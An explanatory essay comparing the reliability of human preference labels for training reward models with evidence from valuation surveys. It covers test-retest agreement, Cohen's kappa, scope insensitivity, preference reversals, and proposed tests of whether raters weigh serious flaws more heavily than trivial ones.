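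Coyne recommends splitting a pipeline's rating task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for the raters on each, so that, for instance, experts judge medical accuracy while a representative sample judges tone. A developer with an existing mixed dataset could take some of its pairs and ask one random group of raters which answer best fits the policy, and another which answer they would rather receive. Where the groups choose differently, the meaning of the original label is unclear until the developer decides which question the original raters were supposed to answer.

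## Whether people repeat their answers

Whatever developers want a label to measure, a person who judges the same pair again should usually give the same answer. *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation* (Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje, 2012) reports a retest of this kind with 172 people in central Germany. Each person chose five times among three plans for wind power in the region. One plan cost nothing extra, while the other two restricted the turbines, for example by keeping them further from homes, and usually added a surcharge to the electricity bill. Eleven months later the same people faced the same choices, and 59% of their answers matched.

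Whether 59% is good depends on why the other answers changed and on how many would have matched by luck.

### Why answers change

People who remember their first answers may repeat them just to seem consistent. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, surveyed a Swiss panel three times about paying to remove traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals from waste water. In the first survey, 250 people were given their first choice again a few questions later, and 80% gave the same answer. Of the 1,000 people who took the first survey, 131 completed all three. Their answers matched 62.5% of the time after six months and 58.9% after two years.

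In the first survey, people changed a fifth of their answers within minutes, even though their circumstances hadn't changed and memory may have helped them repeat themselves. Over the next 18 months, the share of repeated answers fell by less than four more percentage points. It would have fallen much further if preferences had been drifting steadily. The same was true of Converse's political interviews.

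To find out how much people remember, Mørkbak and Olsen, in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, had 25 people in Copenhagen choose among bags of apples in 12 shopping scenarios and repeat the exercise two weeks later. At the end of each session, a draw picked one scenario, and everyone received the apples they had chosen in it and paid for them out of a voucher. People made the same choice in both sessions 78.7% of the time.

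Afterwards, 17 of the 25 people didn't know whether they had changed any answers, and the researchers concluded that memory had little effect. The six people who believed they had kept their answers gave the same answer 90% of the time, while the published percentages imply about 74% for the 17 who didn't know. The six may have remembered more, which would cast some doubt on the researchers' conclusion, or they may have had clearer tastes.

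Learning can change answers too. People may answer less erratically the second time they do a task. Liebe and colleagues estimated that random variation was 14% lower in their retest, although allowing for this barely improved the fit of their model. People can also learn about the good itself. The Copenhagen shoppers took their apples home after the first session, and some may have discovered that they disliked them.

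People who have changed their minds have good reason to answer differently, and researchers can ask about likely causes of the change. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two German surveys. In the second, 17% of people said the crisis had affected them personally, 25% reported a change in their finances, and 58% said they had dealt with the subject of wind power since the first survey. Liebe and colleagues found that none of these groups repeated noticeably fewer choices. Changed circumstances therefore explain little of the 41% of choices that didn't match, unless people failed to notice what had changed their minds.

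Closeness to indifference probably explains more. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, gave 89 students a series of choices between two lotteries, adjusting one prize until each student was nearly indifferent. They then repeated one of these last, closest choices in the same session. Only 70.8% of the answers matched, although the students knew that some of them would play a choice for real money. The changes went in no consistent direction. In the apple study, too, people repeated a choice more often when the options were further apart in estimated utility. Brouwer and colleagues found that people were more likely to repeat choices they had felt certain about. Larger differences between the options also made people more likely to repeat their choices after six months, but not after two years.

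The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this effect. Two independent answers to the same question match 51% of the time when the score gap is 0.3, 62.5% when it is 1.1 and 91% when it is 3. The repeat rate of a preference dataset therefore depends heavily on how many close pairs it contains, and a developer could raise the rate just by choosing easier pairs to repeat.

Some people also change their answers much more than others. If everyone in the German study had repeated each choice with a 59% probability, about 7% of people would have repeated all five and 1% would have repeated none. In fact, 20% repeated all five and 6% repeated none. The split was sharper among the apple buyers. Fourteen repeated at least ten of their 12 choices, while the other 11 averaged about seven, and chance alone would have produced five or six. In data like these, a developer could find and retrain the inconsistent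 raters, which would be less useful if all raters were about equally inconsistent.

### Correcting for lucky matches

Two people flipping coins match half the time, so raw agreement needs a baseline. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when answers match no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always match. To estimate chance agreement, researchers multiply each option's share of the answers in the first round by its share in the second, and add up the results. In the wind power study this gives 0.338, so kappa is (0.587 − 0.338)/(1 − 0.338) = 0.38. On a common scale, this counts as "fair" agreement, but as Liebe and colleagues note, the scale's cut-offs are arbitrary.

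Correcting for chance agreement matters most when comparing studies that offer different numbers of options. If the two restrictive plans in the wind power data are counted as one answer, leaving only the choice between a restrictive plan and the free one, the share of matching answers rises from 59% to 75%. But chance agreement also rises, to 54%, so kappa increases only from 0.38 to 0.46.

Chance agreement is also high when nearly everyone gives the same answer. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* (Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey that described symptoms to patients in English doctors' waiting rooms and asked whether they would want a test for cancer. Two weeks later, 47 of 48 volunteers (98%) gave the same yes-or-no answer. But 88% of people in the main survey had said yes, and at that rate two unrelated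 answers would match 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still about 0.90, but it depends on the few volunteers, at most five, who ever said no.

The same people were much less consistent about money. Those who wanted the test chose a price band, such as £101 to £300, and then accepted or rejected specific sums within it. Of the 43 people who did this twice, 25 (58%) chose the same band both times. Only 14 of 42 (33%) ended on the same sum, and all 14 had either given a round figure, such as £100 or £300, or offered nothing.

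Exact matching is a strict test for sums of money, because it treats a move from £300 to £350 the same as one from £300 to £1,000. It was stricter still in this survey, because anyone who switched bands could not give the earlier figure again. A correlation between the first and second sums counts near misses as partial agreement. Liebe and colleagues cite a review of eight retests of contingent valuation in which these correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, with no clear link to the type of question or the time between tests. The correlation for Whitfill and Slocum's dollar valuations of chatbot answers could fall anywhere in that range. The cancer study suggests that their raters would be more consistent about which answer is better than about how much better it is.

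### Stable choices and stable averages

In the wind power study, individual changes largely cancelled out. Between the two surveys, 69 choices switched from the free plan to the second plan and 51 switched the other way. Between the second and third plans, 73 switched in one direction and 68 in the other. Average willingness to pay differed significantly for only one of eight changes to the plans. People would have paid €1.90 a month in the first survey, and €0.93 in the second, to move turbines from 750 to 1,500 metres away from homes. Liebe and colleagues argue that averages are the fairer test, because individual answers should vary under the model behind a choice experiment. Even so, they rejected the hypothesis that all the weights in the model had stayed the same.

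Finding no significant difference is weak evidence of stability when the estimates are imprecise. In the apple study, the estimated premium for red apples rose from 41 to 74 kroner. Mørkbak and Olsen count this as stable because, with standard errors of 23 and 43 kroner, the difference was not significant. With 25 people, their test could have detected only very large changes.

Averages did change across the Swiss surveys. Among the 131 people who answered all three, the value of a nationwide clean-up, estimated from their choices, fell from 103 francs a year to 77 after six months and was 87 after two years. Among all 304 people who answered the first two surveys, it rose from 106 to 141. The 131 are among the 304, so even the direction of the change between the first two surveys depends on who came back for the third. The researchers also asked people directly for the most they would pay.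 The average answer fell from 103 francs to 96 and then 84, but with usable answers from only 69 people, the decline was not statistically significant.

A reward model also averages over raters. To test how stable its scores are, a developer could train one model on the first round of labels and another on the repeat round, then compare the scores they give to new answers. The studies of text described below measured only whether individuals gave the same answer when asked again.

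### Repeated judgments of text

Researchers who collect labels for text have rarely asked the same person to label the same item twice. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Over a quarter of those 56 didn't make clear how much time passed before annotators labeled the same items again.

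They then ran their own test, in which 16 online workers labelled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The workers judged whether a text was offensive, whether it was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word referred back to something. They repeated 74.2% of their labels, ranging from 69.2% for positive or negative tone to 80.5% for word reference. Different workers agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so these rates would probably have been higher for ordinary texts. Unlike the German and Danish survey respondents, the workers were all about equally consistent.

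Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would reveal why raters disagree. If raters contradict each other but repeat their own answers, they presumably hold different views, but if they also contradict themselves, the text is probably ambiguous. Two experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not predict how often raters agreed with each other or with themselves, and the experts often disagreed on the sorting. A developer can therefore infer from a low repeat rate that something is wrong, but not what. This is a difficulty for any scheme that sorts individual labels into non-attitudes and constructed preferences.

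*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports an even smaller test, of preferences between chatbot answers. Ten people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then compared them again three days later. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details from their past chats and recent life. People preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

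If the 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error on the 68% would be

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32/75) = 0.106,

or about 11 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 57% to 79%. But each person supplied seven or eight comparisons, and some people are more consistent than others. A correlation of just 0.1 between one person's results would widen the margin to about 14 points. Some of the 24 mismatches may also be mild. All 75 original answers expressed a preference, so a person who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as inconsistent without having reversed anything.

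The researchers dropped the "slightly better" answers because people repeated them at a low rate, which left 291 of 673 preferences. A model trained on these predicted people's choices correctly 72.8% of the time. People agreed with themselves at a similar rate, 73.9%, but the model may still have room to improve. If every person picks their favoured answer with probability p, the best possible predictor is right with probability p, while two answers by the same person to the same pair match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 73.9% then implies that p is about 0.85, so prediction could reach about 85%. If people always give the same answer on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is 73.9%. More repeats of each pair would show which case is closer to the truth.

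*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found higher stability. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again in the same session, with the two answers in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. Of the 24 repeated pairs, 16 got the same rating for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. Ratings from two different people were also within a point of each other about 80% of the time, so part of this stability comes from the coarse scale. Similarity is also easier to judge consistently than preference, because raters don't have to weigh accuracy against tone.

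*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions, even though the expert had designed the scheme. Often two readings listed much the same functions but started them one step earlier or later, which a line-by-line kappa counts as disagreement. One reader can't represent raters in general, but a person can evidently be reliable on one question about a text and unreliable on another, so a rater's consistency on one task is a poor guide to their consistency on the next.

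### Surveys and text judgments side by side

Kappa makes the two bodies of evidence roughly comparable, provided that the intervals are similar:

| Interval | Valuation surveys | Judgments of text |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | Brouwer and colleagues: about 0.65 (250 people) | Qiu and colleagues: at most 0.58 to 0.74 (8 people) |
| Three days | – | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*: about 0.36 to 0.46 (10 people) |
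| Two weeks | Mørkbak and Olsen: 0.62 (25 people); Hollinghurst and colleagues, yes or no: about 0.90 (48 people) | Abercrombie and colleagues: at most 0.49 to 0.61 (16 people) |
| Five weeks to two years | Liebe and colleagues: 0.38 (172 people); Brouwer and colleagues: about 0.30 to 0.38 (131 people) | Shvets, functions: 0.17 to 0.29 (1 person) |

The figures marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from published percentages and some assumptions. The Swiss survey figures are based on the two paid options being equally popular. The upper limits are calculated as if people used every label equally often, which makes chance agreement as low as possible. For the chatbot preferences, the lower figure applies if nobody answered "about the same" in the retest, and the higher figure applies if people gave that answer as often as in the main study (18%).

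People repeat their judgments of text no more reliably than their survey answers. This weakens the argument that raters are more trustworthy because they can see both answers. The closest survey equivalent to a preference label is a choice between two options, and Liebe and colleagues summarise two health studies of this kind. Kappa was 0.65 for students who chose between treatments for a knee injury again after two weeks, and 0.64 for older people who chose between care services again after 11 to 60 days. Both values are higher than the estimate for chatbot preferences after three days, but they fall within that estimate's margin of error.

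How consistently people repeat their answers seems to depend more on the time between the two answers than on the field. Kappa is around 0.6 or 0.7 within a session and mostly below 0.4 after several months, in both surveys and text labelling. Abercrombie and colleagues review two older labelling studies in which consistency also fell as the gap grew, from minutes to days in one and from a week to a month in the other. A developer who repeats pairs within a session, or relies on accidental repeats like those in PRISM, will therefore probably overstate how stable the labels are.

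The comparison can't separate the effect of question type from the effect of item difficulty. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts that people disagreed about, while a survey choice between apples is easy for a shopper who hates mealy ones. A better study would have the same people make survey choices and compare chatbot answers, using pairs that divide opinion equally in both tasks. It would repeat a random half of the pairs in each task after an hour and the rest after two weeks.

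## Whether answers reflect the size of a difference

A person can give the same answer every time and still react as strongly to a small difference as to a large one. Economists call this scope insensitivity. They check for it with a scope test, in which they offer more of the good and see whether the stated value rises. A household that would pay $60 to clean up one river should usually pay more to clean up ten. If the survey answers show no difference, they probably measure something other than the value of clean rivers.

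### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, reported the best-known failure of a scope test. They gave questionnaires to shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta. The questionnaire described ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States where migrating waterfowl land and die, and asked what people would pay for a rule requiring covers on the ponds. Three randomly assigned versions gave different numbers of birds that the covers would save each year:

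| Birds saved | Usable answers | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the mean answer by $8, with a margin of error of about $29 because the answers varied so widely. The true rise could therefore be as much as $37, but the data rule out anything near a doubling of the mean.

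Exxon paid for the study after the Valdez spill. Kevin Boyle, a team member, wrote in a later foreword that the company had no influence on the topics or methods. He added that the team chose simple questions that a judge or jury could follow because they expected the results to be used in court.

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) points to several flaws in the bird study. The questionnaires described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who thought in percentages saw three tiny amounts. People filled in the forms by themselves at a mall, and a few named very large sums. One answer of $1,550 in the 2,000-bird group added more than $5 to that group's mean. When Carson analysed a version of the data without the extreme answers, stated payments rose significantly with the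 share of birds saved, from about $47 for almost none to $64 for 2%, though that is still only about a third more money for a hundred times as many birds. Carson concedes that anyone willing to accept evidence from a quick mall survey should probably count the study as a case of scope insensitivity.

David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The median payments in the three groups were $25, $30 and $50, and the means were $84, $62 and $122. Schkade and Payne found no significant difference between the groups. Carson found a significant rise with a test that accounted for the groups' order, and showed that without the two largest answers the means rose at each step ($54, $62 and $88). Neither result is strong evidence, because each group had only about 30 people and Carson chose the analysis after seeing the data.

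### A detectable rise or an adequate one

Carson counted more than 30 scope tests that used separate groups of respondents, although critics were saying by 1997 that almost nobody except Exxon's consultants and Daniel Kahneman had run scope tests. Johnston and colleagues now consider it largely established that surveys can detect differences in scope. The dispute is now about how large the response should be.

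Peter Diamond and colleagues, also working for Exxon, asked separate groups what they would pay to protect wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres, and found no significant difference. Carson and a colleague reanalysed the answers, taking acreage into account, and found that the amounts rose with size (p = 0.01). They also compared two other groups in the same study. One group would pay an average of $29 to protect a single area, and the other $79 to protect all 57 areas, which together had about ten times the acreage. Carson counts this as clear evidence that answers reflect size. A critic could reply that people offered less than three times as much money for about ten times as much land.

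Statistical significance can't settle this, because it depends on the number of people surveyed. If the bird study had found the same $8 rise with about 3,750 people per group, the rise would have been significant, although people would have cared no more about the extra birds. The expert panel that reported on valuation surveys in 1993 made the same point in 1994. According to *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020), the panel wanted surveys to show a plausible response to scope, and warned that a purely statistical definition depends "foolishly" on sample size.

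Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies in which the size of the response could be judged. They concluded that the response was inadequate in all three, including one study that had passed the usual scope test. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who conducted that study, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misread it.

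An adding-up test is one way to judge adequacy. The amount people would pay for two improvements together should equal what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second once they have the first. The test is demanding because errors in all three estimates accumulate. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, objects that a later adding-up test by the same critics depended on an estimate of $434 with a confidence interval from $234 to $2,062.

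Scope elasticity, a simpler measure, is the percentage change in payment for a 1% change in the size of the good. If the elasticity is a constant e, saving 100 times as many birds multiplies the payment by 100^e. People would pay ten times as much if the elasticity were 0.5, and about 2.5 times as much if it were 0.2. The rise from $80 to $88 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.02.

*Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods* (Burrows, Newman and colleagues, 2017) reviews tests that used separate groups and suggests 0.2 or 0.5 as the lowest adequate elasticity. Whitehead sees no objective basis for either number, and says the review counts one study as a failure although its abstract reports a pass. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. BP funded the book that contains the review, and Whitehead had worked for the State of Florida on its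 case against BP.

Whether answers appear to reflect the size of a difference can depend on the statistical test used. In a Norwegian survey, Lopes and Kipperberg asked 1,400 people whether they would pay a yearly tax to prevent an oil spill in the Lofoten islands, and randomly varied the size of the spill. The estimated payments were 1,086 kroner for a small spill, 1,418 for a medium one, 1,639 for a large one and 1,869 for a very large one. The estimates for the smallest and largest spills differed significantly, but the average test across all pairs of sizes was not significant.

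Their formula gives an elasticity of 0.27 between the smallest and largest spills, which passes the 0.2 threshold. The formula divides each change by the midpoint of the two values, so it gives nearly the same result whether the larger spill is 50 or 500 times the size of the smaller one. The published figures imply that the largest spill soiled at least 50 times as much coast as the smallest. A constant elasticity would then be at most 0.14, which is below the threshold.

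### Why payments may rise so little

If people are expressing an attitude towards oiled birds, the number of birds should hardly affect their answers. But low sensitivity to scope has other possible causes, and Lopes and Kipperberg list 13 explanations from the literature.

The most obvious explanation is that each additional unit is worth less. In a study of giant panda habitat, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200. This could explain why a tenfold increase in land doesn't bring in ten times the money. It is harder to believe for the birds. Based on the mean payments, the first 2,000 birds were worth 4 cents each and the other 198,000 about 0.004 cents each, a thousandfold drop. People might really feel this way if they value having the ponds covered, but then the survey is not measuring the value of birds.

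Carson favours poor survey design as the explanation. Respondents may not believe the description, or may fill in details that the researcher left out. In his example, respondents say how much they would pay to buy a habitat to protect two of the five endangered species living there. They can reasonably assume that the purchase will protect all five, and so offer as much as people who were told about all five.

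The Norwegian data partly support this explanation. Some respondents may have offered less to prevent a very large spill because they thought it unlikely. When Lopes and Kipperberg accounted for how likely each person thought the spill was, the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills rose from 0.27 to 0.41, more than with any other factor they tested. Better descriptions can fix this kind of problem, but they would do little for people who are expressing an attitude.

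### What a yes-or-no choice leaves out

A binary preference label records which response the rater preferred, but not by how much. A graded label can record the size of the preference, but raters may not use the grades in proportion to the difference between the responses. Only the graded label can fail as the bird survey did, because the survey's respondents were also free to name a larger sum.

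With binary labels, the Bradley–Terry model must estimate the size of a difference from how often people choose each answer. That frequency depends on the true difference divided by the error in judging it, and the error can vary from one kind of difference to another.

Suppose a spelling mistake makes an answer worse by 0.2 units, and raters judge spelling with an error scale of 0.05. Suppose also that dangerous medical advice makes an answer worse by 20 units, and raters judge it with an error scale of 5. In both cases the difference is 4 times the error scale, so 98% of raters choose the better answer. The reward model learns the same gap for both, although the medical advice is 100 times as bad as the spelling mistake.

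The learned gap could even be smaller for the medical error. Any rater can spot an obvious spelling mistake, but a wrong dose looks much like a right one to someone who doesn't know the drug. If only 60% of raters choose the answer with the correct dose, the learned gap is about 0.4, a tenth of the gap for the spelling mistake.

Whitfill and Slocum point out that most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the label is a single win whether 60 or 98 of 100 raters would have agreed with it. The model has to estimate that frequency from labels on similar pairs.

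### Grades, margins and rankings

The effect of graded labels depends heavily on the numbers that training assigns to the grades. Whitfill and Slocum object that the steps on a rating scale have no fixed proportions, since 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as 1 out of 5. A developer might multiply the loss by 1 for "slightly better" and by 3 for "much better". Correcting a spelling mistake in each of three answers would then count as much as removing dangerous advice from one, even if every rater used the grades exactly as intended.

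Using the same numbers as margins has the same limitation. The developer could replace the 3 with 30, and the grades provide no reason to prefer either. The top grade also has to cover everything from a clearly weaker answer to a lethal one.

ResponseRank, developed by Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids choosing such numbers. It needs only a signal that tends to be higher when a preference is stronger, and it uses the order of the signal's values, not their size. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals: how quickly the rater responded, how many raters agreed, and whether the rater called the preference slight or clear. Because some people read faster than others, the method compares response times only between responses from the same rater.

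The method sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom. Training then adjusts the scores to make this order as probable as possible. At each step, the probability that a comparison comes next is exp(gap) divided by the sum of exp(gap) over all the comparisons not yet placed. For a stronger preference with gap a and a weaker one with gap b, the probability of the correct order is

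e^a/(e^a + e^b + 1) × e^b/(e^b + 1).

The second factor is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for the weaker preference. With only one comparison in the group, the method is therefore the same as ordinary training. With two, the losses differ:

| Gap for stronger preference | Gap for weaker preference | Ordinary loss | ResponseRank loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

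The ordinary loss is lower when the two gaps are equal. The ResponseRank loss is lower when the stronger preference has the wider gap.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices and response times, where they knew the true utilities. It matched the performance of ordinary training with only 61–83% as much data. On MultiPref, training with the agreement signal produced the 3-point gain on RewardBench 2 described earlier, and matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. Response time did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times were harder to interpret because the raters also had to grade the strength of each preference and justify it.

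Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that stated strength probably added so little because people's reports of how strongly they prefer something are noisy, and because the method can only rank comparisons that have different grades. The small gain is weak evidence about whether raters' grades are proportional to the size of the difference, because the dataset had only two grades and the method ignored the distance between them.

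Even the successful signal could make a preference about a spelling mistake look stronger than one about a dose. Four raters will agree about an obvious misspelling, and will probably spot it quickly, but they may disagree about a dose or take longer to judge it. RewardBench also doesn't test whether a model gives serious faults wider gaps, only whether it scores the better answer higher. The 3-point gain therefore shows that the signal helps a reward model choose between answers, but not that the model has learned which differences matter most.

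Kaufmann and colleagues also argue that ordinary training already teaches a model something about the strength of preferences. People choose the better answer more consistently when the true gap between two answers is wider, and the training loss is lower when the model predicts those choice probabilities accurately. A neural network tends to give similar scores to similar answers, so it can combine labels from many pairs to estimate gaps that can't be estimated from a single label.

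Their simulations support this. Ignoring which answer was better, the correlation between the true and learned gaps was consistently above zero for ordinary training, though lower than for ResponseRank. The correlation stayed above zero even when simulated raters made no random errors, so the model must have learned some of the preference strength from how the answers compared with one another.

However, the simulations don't cover the case that worries Whitfill and Slocum, in which raters make much smaller errors about spelling than about medicine. Kaufmann and colleagues also acknowledge that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no firm basis for comparing scores between the two. A developer would need that kind of comparison to decide whether better poems are worth slightly worse medical answers.

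### A scope test for raters

Neither Whitfill and Slocum nor Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether raters' answers change with the size of a planted error. Whitfill and Slocum print two examples whose stated amounts differ widely, at 6.34 and 0.13 after adjustment for each rater's spread. But they drew the examples from the high and low ends of the dataset, so the difference doesn't show how reliably stated amounts follow the seriousness of a fault.

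A developer could test this by taking correct answers to 20 medical questions and making five flawed versions of each. Three versions would contain one, three and ten factual errors respectively, all of similar seriousness. The fourth would contain only a misspelled word, and the fifth only a tenfold overdose. Each kind of flaw would go to a different group of 100 raters, and each rater would compare one flawed answer with the correct original. This pair would be hidden among 20 ordinary pairs that are the same for everyone. Without the ordinary pairs, a rater who sees only a misspelling might call the correct answer "much better" because there is nothing worse to compare it with.

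The test is harder to pass when separate groups grade the different versions, because someone who sees all of them can work out what is being varied and adjust the grades to look consistent. Burrows and colleagues excluded tests that show one person all the versions from their review for this reason. Whitehead replies that every choice experiment asks the same person repeated questions. Paid raters also judge many pairs in a row, so a second version of the test, in which each rater sees several kinds of flaw, would be worthwhile.

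The developer should decide what counts as failure before collecting any data. Suppose the grades run from 0 for "about the same" to 3 for "much better". A reasonable requirement is that the average grade rises by at least 0.5 between one error and ten, and by at least 1 between the misspelling and the overdose. The raters fail if the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below the required amount. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error for the rise is about 0.25 with 100 raters per group. The raters would then fail if the observed rise between one error and ten were 0.2, and pass if it were 0.8. A rise of 0.4 would be statistically significant, but the developer would need more raters to tell whether it met the requirement.

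These thresholds are as open to dispute as the ones for surveys, but a developer can base them on how training will use the grades, by asking how many misspellings would be acceptable to avoid one overdose. If raters grade answers with three errors and ten errors the same, the reason may be that three errors already make an answer useless, so further errors matter less. That explanation doesn't apply when raters grade a misspelling and an overdose the same.

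Binary labels need a different comparison, since nearly everyone would choose the correct answer over any version with a visible flaw. The developer could compare each flawed version with a fixed rival that has another weakness, such as an accurate answer that covers only half the question. The rival serves the same purpose as the price in a valuation survey. If 70% of raters choose the misspelled answer over the rival, far fewer should choose the one with the overdose. If around 70% still do, the labels have failed the test.

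A failure could mean that raters didn't notice the overdose, or that they noticed and gave it too little weight. To find out which, the developer could repeat the test with the errors marked and their consequences explained. If the grades then spread apart, the original raters had missed the errors, and the developer needs experts or a fact-checking step. If the grades stay together, expertise is unlikely to help, and the developer should change the question or the scale.

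Developers can also use the same flawed answers to test a finished reward model, with almost no extra work. If correcting a misspelling raises the model's score as much as correcting a recommended overdose, training will reward the two corrections equally, whatever the raters thought of them.

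## Whether ratings and comparisons give the same order

A developer can ask raters which of two answers is better, or have them score each answer separately and compare the scores. If both formats measure the same preference, they should produce the same ranking. Research on valuation surveys gives some reason to doubt that they will.

### One good, several values

People's answers imply different values for the same good depending on the question format. An open-ended question asks for the most a person would pay, a payment card lists sums to pick from, and a yes-or-no question names a single price. Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, found that yes-or-no questions produced higher average values than open-ended ones. They attributed this to anchoring, in which a number in the question pulls the answer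 towards it. Someone with no clear idea what a clean river is worth may take a price of $200 as a hint that $200 is reasonable.

A low price can pull answers down too, but this hardly affects the average. In a yes-or-no survey, average willingness to pay is the area under the curve that plots the share of yes votes against the price. If anchoring raises that share by 10 percentage points at every price from $100 to $300, the average rises by 0.10 × $200 = $20. If it lowers the share by 10 points at every price below $10, the average falls by only $1.

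Incentives could also explain the difference. Johnston and colleagues note that ordinary open-ended questions give people no incentive to answer truthfully. For instance, a household that expects to pay whatever sum it names has a reason to name a low one. But Green and colleagues saw the same pattern when people estimated matters of fact, and concluded that anchoring was the more likely cause. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that chance in how prices are assigned to questionnaires can also affect the result.

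### Choosing one option and pricing the other higher

Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $45. Both are worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each separately. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in 1971.

A common explanation is that each format gives weight to different features. A price is a sum of money, so the size of the prize influences it more, while the chance of winning matters more in a choice. The same could happen with chatbot answers. In this invented example, accuracy counts for 70% of a comparison but only 50% of a score, and style makes up the rest:

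| | Accuracy | Style | Appeal in a comparison | Separate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Answer B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The rater picks A but gives B the higher score, and would do so every time.

Noise can produce a similar pattern without any change in weights. Suppose everyone prefers the safer of two bets. They choose it 90% of the time but, because pricing is harder, price it higher only 60% of the time. Then 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of people choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher, while 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% do the opposite. This imbalance looks like a systematic reversal, although nobody's preference has changed.

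*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to re-examine 747 experiments. In roughly 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when stating values. But when the researchers looked only at group percentages, stable preferences plus noise could account for 80–90% of the experiments.

The researchers then ran a more powerful test that linked each person's choices to their own valuations. This time they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data, though the rejections could partly reflect their assumption that preferences and noise follow normal distributions. The deviations had no overall direction, since choices looked more cautious in about half the groups and valuations in the other half. The formats do seem to differ, but the traditional account of how they differ is too simple.

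### The first test with chatbot answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first direct test of this kind for language model feedback. A small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs. For 500 of the pairs, 13 online workers scored the answers and another 13 compared them. To convert scores into comparisons, the researchers counted the answer with the higher score as the winner and equal scores as a tie.

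The formats gave different verdicts on 59% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5:

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal scores, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different scores, but a tie in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most mismatches involve a tie in one format, and the study's design affected where ties were common. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left few scores to tell them apart. The researchers told people comparing answers to use the "equally good/bad" option sparingly, but didn't discourage them from giving two answers the same score. For GPT-3.5, the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the answers.

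Ties explain only some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with 50% expected by chance.

However, the human judgments were noisy. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, people's scores and comparisons in the table agree 63% of the time, so changing the format altered verdicts about as much as changing the person did. Both figures are only about 8 points above the roughly 55% expected from unrelated verdicts. The format may still have had some effect, because the table combines three people's answers in each format, which should make them steadier than one person's.

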